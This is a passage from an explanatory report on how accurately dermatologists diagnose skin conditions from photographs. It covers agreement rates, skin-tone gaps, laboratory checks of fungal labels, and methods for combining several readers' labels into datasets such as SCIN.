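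| Tinea (ringworm and related infections) | 38 | 71% | 37% |
| Hives | 39 | 72% | 36% |
| Eczema | 719 | 79% | 32% |
| Seborrhoeic dermatitis | 112 | 73% | 28% |
| Stasis dermatitis (from poor circulation in the legs) | 30 | 60% | 20% |
| Folliculitis (inflamed hair follicles) | 111 | 58% | 18% |
| Post-inflammatory hyperpigmentation | 66 | 56% | 12% |
| Allergic contact dermatitis | 49 | 55% | 4% |

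The percentages are approximate. For one skin cancer, the researchers list 39 agreed cases out of 38, so they must have counted the columns differently.

The conditions at the top have a distinctive look or location, while those further down tend to resemble other conditions on the list. When the panel's leading diagnosis was eczema, its second choice was often psoriasis or tinea. Eczema was also the most common diagnosis in the collection, and keeping only unanimous cases would discard two thirds of the eczema cases.

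Allergic contact dermatitis is a rash caused by touching an allergen, and a photograph seldom shows what the patient touched. The panel was unanimous on only 2 of the 49 cases. Two other dermatologists reviewed 27 cases of the condition and judged that 8 did not have the classic appearance.

Some of the disagreement was about wording. Several clinicians wrote "contact dermatitis" instead of "allergic contact dermatitis", and the scoring rules counted that as wrong because the broader term also covers irritation from soap or chemicals. Post-inflammatory hyperpigmentation is the dark mark left by an earlier rash or injury, and clinicians often named the earlier rash instead. A labeller who writes "acne" for a cheek covered in old acne marks has read the picture correctly but is still marked wrong. Leaving out both conditions raised the average scores of the model and the clinicians by two to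 four percentage points.

Scoring against a panel gave another odd result on five non-infectious red or scaly rashes, including eczema and psoriasis. Dermatologists named one of the five first in 43% of cases, compared with 49% for primary care doctors. Primary care doctors are unlikely to know eczema better, and dermatologists may have more often named a rarer diagnosis outside the five. On fungal infections, dermatologists did clearly better, at 68% to 51%.

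Google's model, which is now of historical interest, matched the panel's diagnosis with its first answer in 67% of the 963 cases and with one of its first three in 90%. Its training labels came from dermatologists reading the same kind of pictures, so the scores show how well it predicted a panel's vote. The comparison on three answers also somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the dermatologists it was compared with could list fewer than three diagnoses when they felt sure.

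Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that unanimity is a useful sign of an easy case. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) had panels of three review 2,500 electronic consultations from Stanford. When all three panellists agreed, the Stanford dermatologist who handled the original consultation had listed the panel's diagnosis among the first three more than 90% of the time. The Stanford dermatologists also matched the panel more often on photographs taken by patients than on those taken in clinics, so patients' photographs are not necessarily harder to label.

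### Photographs compared with an examination

Stragyte, Mikalauskas and colleagues (September 2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Smartphone-Based Patient-Initiated Store-and-Forward Teledermatology*, recruited 83 adults who had sent phone pictures of a skin problem to a hospital in Kaunas, Lithuania. An experienced dermatologist and a beginner each diagnosed the patients from the pictures alone, then examined them in person a median of four days later.

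The headline figure of 92% agreement for the experienced dermatologist only measures whether a problem was placed among moles and melanomas or among everything else. For the exact diagnosis, the experienced dermatologist's two answers differed in 20 of the 83 cases (24%) and the beginner's in 19. The dermatologists could remember their earlier answers, which probably made the photographs look more reliable than they were.

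The two dermatologists also agreed with each other more often from photographs (80 of 83 cases) than in person (72 of 83). This higher agreement does not seem to reflect greater accuracy, since each of them later changed almost a quarter of the photograph diagnoses. Perhaps a photograph leads different readers to the same obvious answer, while an examination reveals details that they weigh differently. From the photographs, both failed to recognise the one biopsy-confirmed carcinoma as malignant.

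Stragyte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which remote and in-person diagnoses agreed in 69% of cases, or 71% when dermatologists made both. In a study of children's skin conditions, diagnoses from parents' photographs matched the in-person diagnosis 83% of the time, and 89% when the photographs were good enough. In-person examination is also fallible, so the photograph reader will have been right in some of the disagreements.

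### A test built from look-alike diseases

Dermatologists score far lower when a test concentrates on rashes that look alike. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed physicians in 39 countries single photographs with no patient history, and the physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each. The 364 photographs covered 46 diseases, but 78% of them showed just eight.

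The main analysis covers 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care doctors who completed at least ten pictures. The dermatologists' first diagnosis was correct for 27% of the pictures, and one of their three diagnoses was correct for 38%. The corresponding figures for primary care doctors were 14% and 19%. Dermatologists did significantly better on seven of the eight main diseases.

The choice of diseases explains much of this. The table lists the eight diseases and the share of participants in All of Us, a large US health research programme, who have each one. The last column gives the gap in dermatologists' first-diagnosis accuracy between light skin (types I–IV) and dark skin (types V–VI), where it was statistically significant.

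| Disease | Pictures in the test | Share of All of Us participants | Percentage points lower on dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atopic dermatitis (the most familiar eczema) | 31 | 2.69% | 18 |
| Lyme disease | 30 | 0.86% | 20 |
| Lichen planus | 32 | 0.53% | – |
| Pityriasis rosea | 33 | 0.36% | 19 |
| Dermatomyositis | 34 | 0.13% | – |
| Secondary syphilis | 29 | 0.10% | – |
| Pityriasis rubra pilaris | 47 | 0.02% | – |
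| Cutaneous T-cell lymphoma | 48 | under 0.01% | 10 |

Atopic dermatitis is at least 269 times as common in that population as cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, the group that includes mycosis fungoides, yet the test had more pictures of the lymphoma. A dermatologist who calls a doubtful scaly patch eczema will usually be right in a clinic, but in this test the same habit led to missed lymphomas. Dermatologists named the lymphoma first for only 18% of its pictures, though they hardly ever gave that diagnosis to other conditions.

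The format of Groh's study also made diagnosis harder. Google's dermatologists usually had several photographs and a short history, while Groh's participants had one picture and could not ask whether the rash itched or how long it had lasted. They typed their answers with the help of a list of 445 possible diagnoses, so a guess was unlikely to be right. By contrast, 98% of the dermatologists and primary care doctors recognised the first picture, a woman with acne, which the researchers included to check that people were paying attention.

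Mislabelled pictures could also lower the scores. The images came from textbooks, online atlases, search engines and teaching slides, and three dermatologists checked the labels by looking at the pictures, so the reference is itself largely an image label. However, if bad labels from the web were the main problem, textbook pictures, whose labels ought to be the most reliable, should have been rare among the main-disease images that no dermatologist got right. They made up 15% of those images, compared with 11% of all main-disease images. Three dermatologists who later looked at the hardest pictures judged them to be atypical examples.

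Each picture had about seven answers from dermatologists. The most common first diagnosis was correct 48% of the time, compared with 27% for individual dermatologists. A majority label on diseases like these would still be wrong about half the time.

After each answer, participants saw a suggestion from a model and could revise their diagnosis. With suggestions from a model that was right for 47% of the pictures, dermatologists' first-diagnosis accuracy on the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36%, and primary care doctors' from 13% to 22%. The accuracy gap between light and dark skin grew by five percentage points for the primary care doctors. Participants also used the button for replacing their leading diagnosis nine percentage points less often when it was the bottom button instead of the top one. Labels collected with a tool that proposes diagnoses will therefore partly reflect the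 tool's suggestions and layout.

### Skin tone and the colour of a rash

Across all the diseases in Groh's experiment, the dermatologists' first diagnoses were five percentage points less accurate on dark skin. They also said they would biopsy the lymphoma less often on dark skin, and atopic dermatitis and pityriasis rosea more often. A dataset that relies on biopsies to identify lymphoma among its rashes would then miss more cases in dark-skinned patients.

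A German survey found much larger gaps. In *Comparison of visual diagnostic accuracy of dermatologists practicing in Germany*, Krefting, Moelleken and colleagues (2024) showed 129 dermatologists and trainees 24 photographs, one of light skin and one of dark skin for each of 12 diseases. Participants named the disease correctly in 72% of answers for light skin and 53% for dark skin. The table leaves out Kaposi sarcoma and dark streaks in the nail.

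| Disease | How doctors had confirmed it | Correct, light skin | Correct, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringworm of the body | Biopsy or laboratory test | 60.0% | 11.5% |
| Ringworm of the scalp | Biopsy or laboratory test | 73.3% | 91.8% |
| Herpes simplex | Biopsy or laboratory test | 70.9% | 37.9% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis (a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug) | Biopsy or laboratory test | 61.6% | 41.9% |
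| Folliculitis decalvans (scarring scalp inflammation) | Biopsy or laboratory test | 29.7% | 24.5% |
| Shingles | Examination by four dermatologists | 97.9% | 86.3% |
| Acne | Examination by four dermatologists | 96.8% | 46.7% |
| Atopic dermatitis | Examination by four dermatologists | 92.3% | 71.4% |
| Psoriasis | Examination by four dermatologists | 88.8% | 30.3% |
| Acne keloidalis (bumps and scars on the nape) | Examination by four dermatologists | 40.7% | 51.1% |

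Redness is one of the main clues to an inflamed rash on light skin. On dark skin the same inflammation may look violet, grey or brown, or may not show at all. The participants estimated that about 5% of their patients had dark skin, so most had little practice diagnosing rashes on it. They were better at recognising scalp ringworm on dark skin than on light skin. Krefting and colleagues suggest this may be because ringworm of the scalp is more common in dark-skinned people, so doctors expect it there.

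Each percentage in the table is based on a single photograph, so if the picture of acne on dark skin was unusual, the 46.7% may not hold for acne on dark skin generally. Groh's experiment used about 30 to 50 pictures for each main disease and is the better guide to the size of the gap, although it covered few of the same conditions. Google's agreement figures are of little use here because only 102 of its 3,756 test cases had type V or VI skin.

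### Fungal infections checked in the laboratory

Laboratories can test for fungus directly, so researchers can check whether photograph-based labels of fungal infections are correct. The labels have performed poorly in these checks.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2020) enrolled 90 patients with abnormal nails, mostly toenails, at a Seoul hospital for *Prospective, comparative evaluation of a deep neural network and dermoscopy*, a study of nail fungus. Every patient had both a microscope test and a fungal culture, and 57 were positive on at least one. Five dermatologists judged from photographs whether each nail had a fungal infection. Their average sensitivity was 73.0% and their specificity 49.7%, which works out to a correct answer for about 64% of the patients, compared with 63% if every nail had been called infected.

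Thickened, discoloured nails look alike whatever the cause, so examining the nail in person may not be much more accurate than judging it from a photograph. Li, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Diagnostic Accuracy of Onychomycosis*, looked at 93 toenail clippings that dermatologists in Boston had sent to confirm a fungal infection they had already diagnosed. A stain for fungus was positive in 75%. In the Seoul study, 77% of the nails that a dermatologist called infected from a photograph were infected. The patients differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the photograph is the main obstacle.

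There is less evidence on skin. At a Florida conference in 2016, dermatologists looked at 13 photographs and answered only whether each showed a fungal infection. More than half the audience answered correctly for 8 of the photographs, and more than three quarters did so for only 4, according to The Hospitalist. People came and went during the session, and only 15 to 33 of them answered, Dermatology Times reported. Krefting's photograph of ringworm on light skin had a similar result, with 60% of answers correct.

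Tests often fail to confirm a suspected fungal infection. *Conventional Diagnostic Approaches to Dermatophytosis* reports that 20.8% of 3,208 samples from patients with a suspected fungal infection at an Italian clinic contained dermatophytes, the fungi that cause ringworm. In *A Prospective Cohort Study Comparing Microscopy and Culture*, Monteiro, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 268 scrapings from suspected infections in Singapore, of which 67 were positive under the microscope and 42 in culture. These rates can't serve as error rates for labels, since a doctor may send a scraping to rule out an unlikely infection, and some of the Italian samples without dermatophytes may have contained other fungi.

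Laboratory tests also miss infections. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that microscopy detects between 53% and 82% of fungal nail infections and culture under 60%. Only 22 of their own 57 positive patients tested positive on both. Some of the 33 "uninfected" patients may well have had a fungal infection, in which case the dermatologists' specificity was slightly higher than measured. Requiring both tests would give dataset builders more reliable negatives.

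Most photographs of ringworm in medical records probably show cases that were never tested. Guidance generally recommends routine testing only for suspected scalp and nail infections, according to *Healthcare Provider Testing Practices for Tinea and Familiarity with Antifungal-Drug-Resistant Tinea*, a US study. A diagnosis of body ringworm in these records is usually one clinician's impression, even if that clinician saw the patient.

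### When ringworm gets the label "eczema"

Mistaking ringworm for eczema matters more than most mistakes about rashes because steroid cream, the usual treatment for eczema, makes ringworm worse. The cream calms inflammation, so the redness and itching may fade at first, but it also weakens the skin's defence against the fungus, which keeps spreading. The rash can lose its scaly ring, which doctors call tinea incognito, or hidden ringworm. At the next appointment it looks even less like a fungal infection, and the doctor may prescribe a stronger steroid.

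Adam Friedman, the George Washington University dermatologist who helped run the Florida survey, told Dermatology Times about a patient with ringworm all over her body whose doctors had treated her for eczema with a steroid from the strongest class. He follows the rule "If it scales, you scrape it," which he learned from a mentor.

Mistaking eczema for ringworm usually does less harm than the reverse. Liu and colleagues point out that a doctor who can't do a skin scraping may try an antifungal cream first, because it could cure ringworm and is unlikely to aggravate eczema. But patients can end up on medicine they don't need. In the Seoul study, 27 of the 33 patients whose tests found no fungus had received an antifungal on their first visit.

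This error can compound in a dataset. If doctors treat a ringworm patient for eczema and then photograph the altered rash, a labeller looking at the picture has even more reason to write "eczema". A model trained on such pictures learns to classify the altered ringworm as eczema, and may recommend the steroid cream that disguised it. People with dark skin are probably most at risk, since nearly nine in ten of Krefting's participants failed to recognise the body ringworm in the dark-skinned patient. Asking patients one question, whether they had already used a steroid, and recording the answer would help labellers a good deal.

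### Mpox, scabies, impetigo and syphilis

Doctors who have experience with a disease may not recognise it in a photograph. Bourner, Garcia-Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in clinical diagnosis of Clade I Mpox*, asked 16 clinicians to tell mpox from chickenpox in 17 sets of photographs. PCR had confirmed every diagnosis. Half of the clinicians had each managed more than 50 patients with Clade I, the deadlier type of mpox virus, which is found mainly in central Africa.

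A median of 75% of the clinicians were right on each picture set, with a range of 25% to 100%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Kappa was 0.22. Neither confidence nor the number of patients managed correlated with accuracy, although 16 clinicians are too few to rule out a modest link. The clinicians seemed to do better when all the sores in a picture were at the same stage. A clinician at the bedside would also know about fever, swollen glands and local outbreaks.

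In the school screening described in *Scabies and impetigo in Timor-Leste*, a paediatric infectious disease specialist judged photographs of 208 children without knowing what the field examiners had found. The specialist and the examiners agreed on whether scabies was present in 79% of cases (kappa 0.57) and on whether impetigo, a bacterial infection with crusted sores, was present in 80% (kappa 0.55).

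For scabies, the examiners found cases that the specialist couldn't confirm, perhaps because the mites' burrows are hard to photograph. For impetigo, most disagreements were over cases that the specialist saw but the examiners had not recorded, and the researchers suspect the examiners missed them. There were no scrapings or swabs to show which diagnoses were correct.

Syphilis is well known for resembling other diseases, and there is little evidence on how well clinicians recognise it in photographs. For *Exploring artificial intelligence for differentiating early syphilis from other skin lesions*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 260 pictures from published case reports and kept only those with a diagnosis supported by a blood test. A blood test can't confirm lichen sclerosus, an inflammatory disease also in the set, so for those pictures it presumably served to rule out syphilis.

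The model was right for 75% of the test pictures but found only 61% of the syphilis cases. The researchers did not test any clinicians on the same pictures, and most of the syphilis cases looked typical, as published examples tend to. The result therefore gives little idea of how often a labeller would mistake syphilis for something else in ordinary practice.

### Ranking the conditions

The table ranks conditions from best to worst supported by the evidence for labelling them from photographs. Agreement figures are the share of Google's cases in which all three panellists chose the same diagnosis, unless otherwise noted.

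| Conditions | Do dermatologists agree? | Is the label correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Acne, hidradenitis | 62–66% | No independent check exists |
| Vitiligo, alopecia areata, common warts | 60–74% | Biopsy could check, but doctors seldom need one |
| Shingles | Not measured | 98% (light skin) and 86% (dark skin) matched an examination, on one picture each; PCR could check |
| Psoriasis | 55% | Biopsy is only a partial check |
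| Hives | 36% | Fading within a day is a partial check |
| Eczema, seborrhoeic dermatitis | 28–32% | No independent check exists, though a scraping can show that the rash is ringworm |
| Scabies, impetigo | Not measured | 79–80% matched a field examination, without laboratory tests |
| Mpox or chickenpox | Kappa 0.22 | Median of 75% correct against PCR |
| Ringworm of the body | 37% for all tinea | 60% (light skin) and 12% (dark skin) correct against laboratory tests, on one picture each |
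| Fungal nail infection | Not measured | About 64% correct against laboratory tests, no better than calling every nail infected |
| Folliculitis, stasis dermatitis, post-inflammatory hyperpigmentation | 12–20% | Mostly no independent check |
| Allergic contact dermatitis | 4% | Patch testing could check; the photograph rarely shows the cause |
| Secondary syphilis, early skin lymphoma | Not measured | Blood test or biopsy needed; dermatologists named the lymphoma first for 18% of its pictures |

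Acne and vitiligo are at the top because dermatologists agree about them and few other common conditions look like them. A biopsy can confirm vitiligo by showing that the skin has lost its pigment-producing cells, but Liu and colleagues had no biopsy results to compare with the panel's labels. Acne has no such test, so the label most dermatologists would give is about as good as a label can be.

Ringworm ranks below eczema even though Google's panels were unanimous about ringworm slightly more often. Researchers have compared dermatologists' answers about fungal infections with laboratory results and found many errors. Eczema labels have never been tested in a comparable way, and eczema might rank lower if they were. Some of the pictures in any large eczema collection are presumably ringworm, and a few may be lymphoma.

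The order of the upper rows is most reliable for light skin. Fewer than half of Krefting's participants recognised acne on dark skin, and fewer than a third recognised psoriasis. These results come from one photograph of each condition, so the evidence is weak, but it is enough to justify asking for diagnoses from an examination when many of the patients in a dataset have dark skin, even for conditions that seem easy to recognise.

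## Collecting and combining dermatologists' labels

Researchers who label acne, psoriasis or common warts from photographs instead of biopsies must choose the dermatologists, decide how many should read each case and what they should know about the patient, and combine their answers into one label. SCIN, a public set of pictures that Google and Stanford gathered from internet users, is a good example because its creators published most of these choices and other researchers have tried to reuse the labels.

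### How SCIN got its labels

For *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) showed advertisements to American adults who were searching for skin problems on their phones. People who responded uploaded one to three photographs, ideally a close-up, an angled view and a wider shot of the body part. They could also give details such as their age, how long they had had the problem, how it felt to the touch and whether it itched. In eight months from March 2023, the team collected 10,408 usable images from 5,033 contributions. More than half of the people who gave a duration had had the problem for less than a week.

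Ten US dermatologists with 5 to 35 years of experience labelled the pictures. Three dermatologists reviewed each of the first 750 contributions with self-reported facts, and one reviewed each of the rest. Each dermatologist chose possible diagnoses from a list of 419 conditions and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the answers into a weighted differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions, each with a share of the total weight.

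Ward and colleagues warn that these labels are not equivalent to a clinical diagnosis. Nobody examined, tested or followed up the contributors, so SCIN has no data for checking whether a label is right or whether confident labels are right more often than doubtful ones.

### Choosing and screening the readers

Board certification doesn't guarantee that a dermatologist will label photographs consistently. For Google's earlier teledermatology study, Liu and colleagues had each candidate label 147 cases and compared the answers with those of a panel of three experienced dermatologists. Only candidates whose top three diagnoses included the panel's answer more than 60% of the time could label the test set. The researchers set the threshold low to allow for legitimate disagreement on hard cases.

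Screening readers against a panel's labels favours those who think like the panel. A dermatologist who is unusually good at spotting early skin lymphoma could score lower as a result. Testing readers on cases with a biopsy, PCR or skin scraping result would avoid this and also show which mistakes each reader tends to make. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation using training performance* uses a similar idea with members of the public. Users of a phone app classified pictures of skin lesions and won daily prizes for accuracy on a training set, and the study tests whether their training scores help in combining their answers on 1,511 other images.

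People who label images should also be familiar with the kind of patients shown, as the German dermatologists' poor results on dark skin suggest. Labellers' backgrounds can affect even simple judgements. For SCIN, trained annotators in the United States and India rated skin tone in the same pictures, and the Indian group put 10% of cases in the lightest category, compared with 4% for the American group.

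Dermatologists labeling images need a shared vocabulary before they start. Liu and colleagues gave their labelers a search box covering more than 20,000 medical terms, then had three dermatologists map every answer to one of 421 conditions. These conditions were meant to be just specific enough for a doctor outside dermatology to know what to do next. For example, "alopecia" (hair loss) was too broad, but a rash's location on the body was usually unnecessary detail.

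SCIN's list is finer in places. Dolphin and Knowles (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* that it has separate entries for ringworm of the body, groin and feet. Two readers who both recognise a fungal infection can therefore count as disagreeing. It is safer to decide which terms to merge before anyone has seen the results.

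### What the readers see, and when they decline

A short patient history is easy to collect and probably worth including. When Liu and colleagues gave their model patients' answers as well as photographs, its accuracy rose by four to five percentage points. Most of the gain came from a few answers, mainly the type of problem, any history of psoriasis and how long the problem had lasted. Extra photographs also helped, but much less after the second or third. Dermatologists may use the same information differently from a model. For rashes, the history should include any earlier use of a steroid cream.

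Each reader should work alone, without seeing other readers' answers or a model's suggestions, which swayed the dermatologists in Groh's experiment.

Readers also need a way to decline to diagnose. In Liu and colleagues' labelling tool, readers recorded whether the patient had more than one condition, then whether they could give any diagnosis. "No" covered poor photographs, barely visible disease and too little information. It would be better to record these reasons separately, because a blurred picture gives a model no information, whereas a sharp picture of a rash that no dermatologist can name is a hard case that will occur in real use.

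The rule for dropping cases also matters. Liu and colleagues removed a test case if most of its readers couldn't diagnose it, but removed a training case only if none of them could. Requiring all readers to agree that a case can be diagnosed can discard much of a dataset. In the public version of SCIN, Dolphin and Knowles found that all three readers judged the images good enough to diagnose in only 318 (44%) of the 716 cases with three readers. Keeping only those cases would leave images that are easier to diagnose than the ones people actually take.

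### Did the history or the extra readers help?

Ward and colleagues report that dermatologists could diagnose 93% of the contributions that had ten self-reported facts and three readers (614 of 658), compared with 59% of those that had no facts and one reader (452 of 767). Because the number of readers also differed, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the patient history.

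The extra readers alone could explain the difference. Suppose each of three readers can name a condition in 59% of cases, independently of the others, and a case counts as diagnosable when at least one of them can. All three then fail in 0.41³, or 7%, of cases, so 93% count as diagnosable.

Readers aren't independent, because none of them can diagnose from a blurred photograph, so the history probably helped somewhat. Dolphin and Knowles's count gives a rough idea of how much. If all three readers could diagnose 44% of cases and at least one could diagnose 93%, then only one or two could diagnose another 49%. An average reader could diagnose between 61% and 77% of cases, which is 2 to 18 percentage points more than the single readers who weren't given the history. The two counts cover slightly different cases, and people who answer every question may also take better photographs. A proper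 test would give dermatologists the same pictures and randomly include or omit the history.

Confidence was only weakly correlated with the number of facts (0.15) and the sharpness of the photographs (0.05), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

### Turning several ranked lists into one

Ward and colleagues combined their readers' answers with a method from Liu and colleagues' study. It has four steps.

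1. Map each diagnosis to the shared list of conditions. If a reader has named the same condition twice, keep the higher confidence.
2. Rank each reader's conditions by confidence.
3. Give the reader's first condition a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Tied conditions share the weights of the places they occupy.
4. Add up each condition's weights across readers, then divide by the total so that the final weights add up to 1.

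In an invented example, three dermatologists look at a scaly patch. The numbers in brackets are their confidence ratings.

| | Dermatologist A | Dermatologist B | Dermatologist C | Sum | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 1 (4) | 1/3 (1) | 0.75 (2) | 2.08 | 0.43 |
| Ringworm | 1/2 (3) | 1/2 (3) | 0.75 (2) | 1.75 | 0.36 |
| Psoriasis | – | 1 (4) | – | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Dermatologist C is equally unsure about eczema and ringworm, so each gets 3/4, the average of 1 and 1/2. Eczema comes first overall. Nobody ranked ringworm alone in first place, but it comes a close second because it is on all three lists. Knowing this is useful because a skin scraping could show whether the patient has ringworm.

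The final weights are not probabilities, so a weight of 0.43 doesn't mean that the patch has a 43% chance of being eczema. Confidence ratings only set the order of a reader's conditions, so dermatologist C would have had the same influence with two ratings of 5 as with two ratings of 2. A reader who lists three conditions also adds more total weight (1.83) than a reader who is sure of one (1).

These quirks matter most when a case has only one reader, as most SCIN cases do. If that reader names one condition, it gets a weight of 1. Two conditions get 0.67 and 0.33, and three get 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, unless the reader rated some of them equally. A weight of 1 can therefore mean that three dermatologists independently gave the same single diagnosis, or that one dermatologist guessed with a confidence of 1. Users can tell these cases apart with the confidence ratings in the public files, and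 should do so before treating a high weight as a reliable label.

Dolphin and Knowles tried to apply the published rule, but in some cases their weights differed from SCIN's by up to 0.17. They suspect an undocumented rule for ties or duplicates. Publishing the code along with the labels would prevent this.

### Majority votes and models of reader error

A majority vote is simpler and easier to explain, but it fails when the readers split three ways, and it ignores second choices. In the example above, no first diagnosis has a majority. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) criticises collapsing several opinions into one label, and cites earlier work in which the ranking of entries in medical-imaging contests changed depending on which readers were chosen and how their answers were combined. Whichever method a dataset uses, its makers should publish every reader's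 answers so that others can try different methods.

Both the majority vote and the weighted vote treat all dermatologists as equally reliable. The Dawid–Skene model instead estimates a confusion matrix for each dermatologist, a table showing how often they give each diagnosis for each true condition.

In another invented example, three dermatologists label spots as melanomas or moles, and one spot in five is a melanoma. Readers A and B each label 90% of melanomas correctly, but also label half of the moles as melanomas. Reader C also labels 90% of melanomas correctly, but mislabels only 5% of moles. If A and B label a spot as a melanoma and C labels it as a mole, the majority label is melanoma.

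Given the dermatologists' error rates, the lesion is probably a mole, even though A and B labeled it melanoma and only C labeled it a mole. A and B are each 1.8 times as likely to say "melanoma" about a melanoma as about a mole (90% against 50%). C is 9.5 times as likely to say "mole" about a mole as about a melanoma (95% against 10%). Before the labels are considered, the odds of melanoma are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 1.8 twice and dividing by 9.5 gives about 0.085 to 1, or a probability of 8%.

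In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the software estimates them from the labels. It starts with something like the majority vote, works out how often each reader disagreed with it, uses those rates to recalculate the probable diagnosis for each case, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

This requires a record of who gave each label, and readers who have many cases in common. The public version of SCIN has neither. According to Google's *SCIN* announcement, the dataset contains the individual labels, but Dolphin and Knowles found them merged into one list per case, with no record of which dermatologist gave each one. They tried to separate the readers' labels by assuming that each reader listed diagnoses in order of falling confidence, so a rise in confidence would mark the start of the next reader's list. This worked for only 78 of the 318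 cases.

The number of conditions is another obstacle. With 419 conditions, each reader's confusion matrix would have more than 175,000 cells, almost all of them empty. The method is better suited to a few broad classes, such as melanoma, mole and other.

Dawid–Skene also assumes that a reader's mistakes depend on the disease and not on the particular image. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses such a model to simulate nine dermatologists reading each image in a public set, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. Real images of the same disease vary greatly in difficulty. If most readers mistake pink melanomas for moles, the model will label them as moles and lower its accuracy estimate for a dermatologist who identified them correctly.

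For a typical rash dataset with three readers per case, a weighted vote is a sensible default. Dawid–Skene is worth the extra effort when the same readers have labelled hundreds of cases in a few classes, especially if a biopsy or laboratory result establishes the diagnosis for some of those cases.

### What agreement shows

When several dermatologists agree on a diagnosis, another dermatologist will probably agree too, but this doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct. In the Stanford consultations that Rikhye and colleagues reviewed, the original dermatologist's top three diagnoses for pictures taken in clinics included the panel's answer 92% of the time when all three panellists agreed, 75% when two agreed and 62% when all three differed.

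Dermatologists' agreement on pictures from the public can be low. In the 78 SCIN cases where Dolphin and Knowles could separate the labels by reader, a dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the combined first choice of the other two 28.6% of the time. In 74.4% of comparisons, at least one diagnosis on the dermatologist's list was also on another reader's list. These cases were harder than average, and closely related diagnoses, such as ringworm at different body sites, counted as disagreement.

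Adding readers removes random errors, but not errors that most readers share. The table shows this with invented numbers for 100 melanomas. In both columns, a single reader recognises 72 of them on average. In the middle column, every melanoma is equally hard to recognise. In the right-hand column, 20 of the melanomas look like harmless moles, and a reader has a 20% chance of recognising each of those, compared with 85% for each of the other 80.

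| Readers per case | Majority is right: all melanomas equally hard | Majority is right: 20 look like moles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 81 | 77 |
| 9 | 92 | 80 |
| 21 | 98 | 80 |

If the melanomas are equally hard to recognize, the majority vote of 21 readers is almost always right. If 20 of them look harmless, the majority vote levels off at 80 correct diagnoses, and labels beyond the ninth reader add nothing. Real readings are probably closer to the second case, in the right-hand column, because some images mislead most dermatologists.

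### Images that everyone misreads

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five image-recognition networks on ISIC 2019, a public set of about 25,000 dermatoscopic images. Every image was tested by networks that had not seen it in training. All five networks misclassified the same 823 images. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have shared between zero and three.

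The networks had all learned from the same data, so they might have learned to make the same errors. To check, the researchers showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 of the difficult images mixed with 80 control images that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists could see basic patient data but not the reference diagnosis.

| | Difficult images | Control images |
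|---|---|---|
| Majority label matched the reference | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Kappa between majority label and reference | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Kappa among the six dermatologists | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| Melanomas recognised | 53% (31 of 58) | 90% (9 of 10) |
| Basal cell carcinomas recognised | 0 of 14 | 5 of 8 |

These figures exclude images without a majority diagnosis. On the control images, the majority label agreed with the reference more than the dermatologists agreed with one another, as expected when pooling cancels out scattered errors. On the difficult images, the dermatologists agreed with one another more than their majority label agreed with the reference, so they shared some errors. This comparison is only rough because the two kinds of kappa are calculated differently.

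Some of the difficult images may have had the wrong reference diagnosis, because choosing images on which every network disagrees with the label also tends to select mislabelled images. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and 245 of those had a biopsy. The biopsies rule out most careless labelling, but pathologists often disagree about early melanoma, so some of the 18 melanomas that the dermatologists called moles may have been moles. Pathology errors are a less likely explanation for the basal cell carcinomas, which the dermatologists mostly called actinic keratosis or squamous cell carcinoma.

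Poor photography also explains some of the difficulty. The dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other quality problems, and such images were more common in the difficult group. The researchers also tried to detect blurred images automatically, but a setting that caught 83% of the images the dermatologists had flagged would also have thrown out 37% of the good ones. For now, it is better to ask the dermatologists to identify poor images.

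The study compares the two extremes, and most images fall between them, but it shows that a network's mistakes can help researchers decide where to spend money on biopsies or laboratory tests. If a model trained on part of a dataset keeps disagreeing with a label, asking more dermatologists to label the image may only confirm a mistake they share.

### Checking confidence against biopsy

A few studies have compared dermatologists' stated confidence with biopsy results. The largest, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024), covers lesions that doctors at eight German hospitals removed because they suspected melanoma. Before the operation, a dermatologist examined the patient, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The counts below come from the published sensitivity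 and specificity at each confidence level, for 1,571 lesions.

| Confidence | Lesions | Right about whether it was melanoma | Melanomas recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 50% | 7 of 13 |
| 2 | 111 | 62% | 17 of 34 |
| 3 | 424 | 70% | 77 of 141 |
| 4 | 575 | 83% | 151 of 206 |
| 5 | 425 | 89% | 227 of 259 |

The dermatologists were right about half the time at the lowest confidence level and nine times out of ten at the highest. But their confidence was much more reliable when they thought a lesion was melanoma. At confidence 5, 227 of the 240 lesions they called melanoma (95%) were melanomas, but so were 32 of the 185 they called something else (17%).

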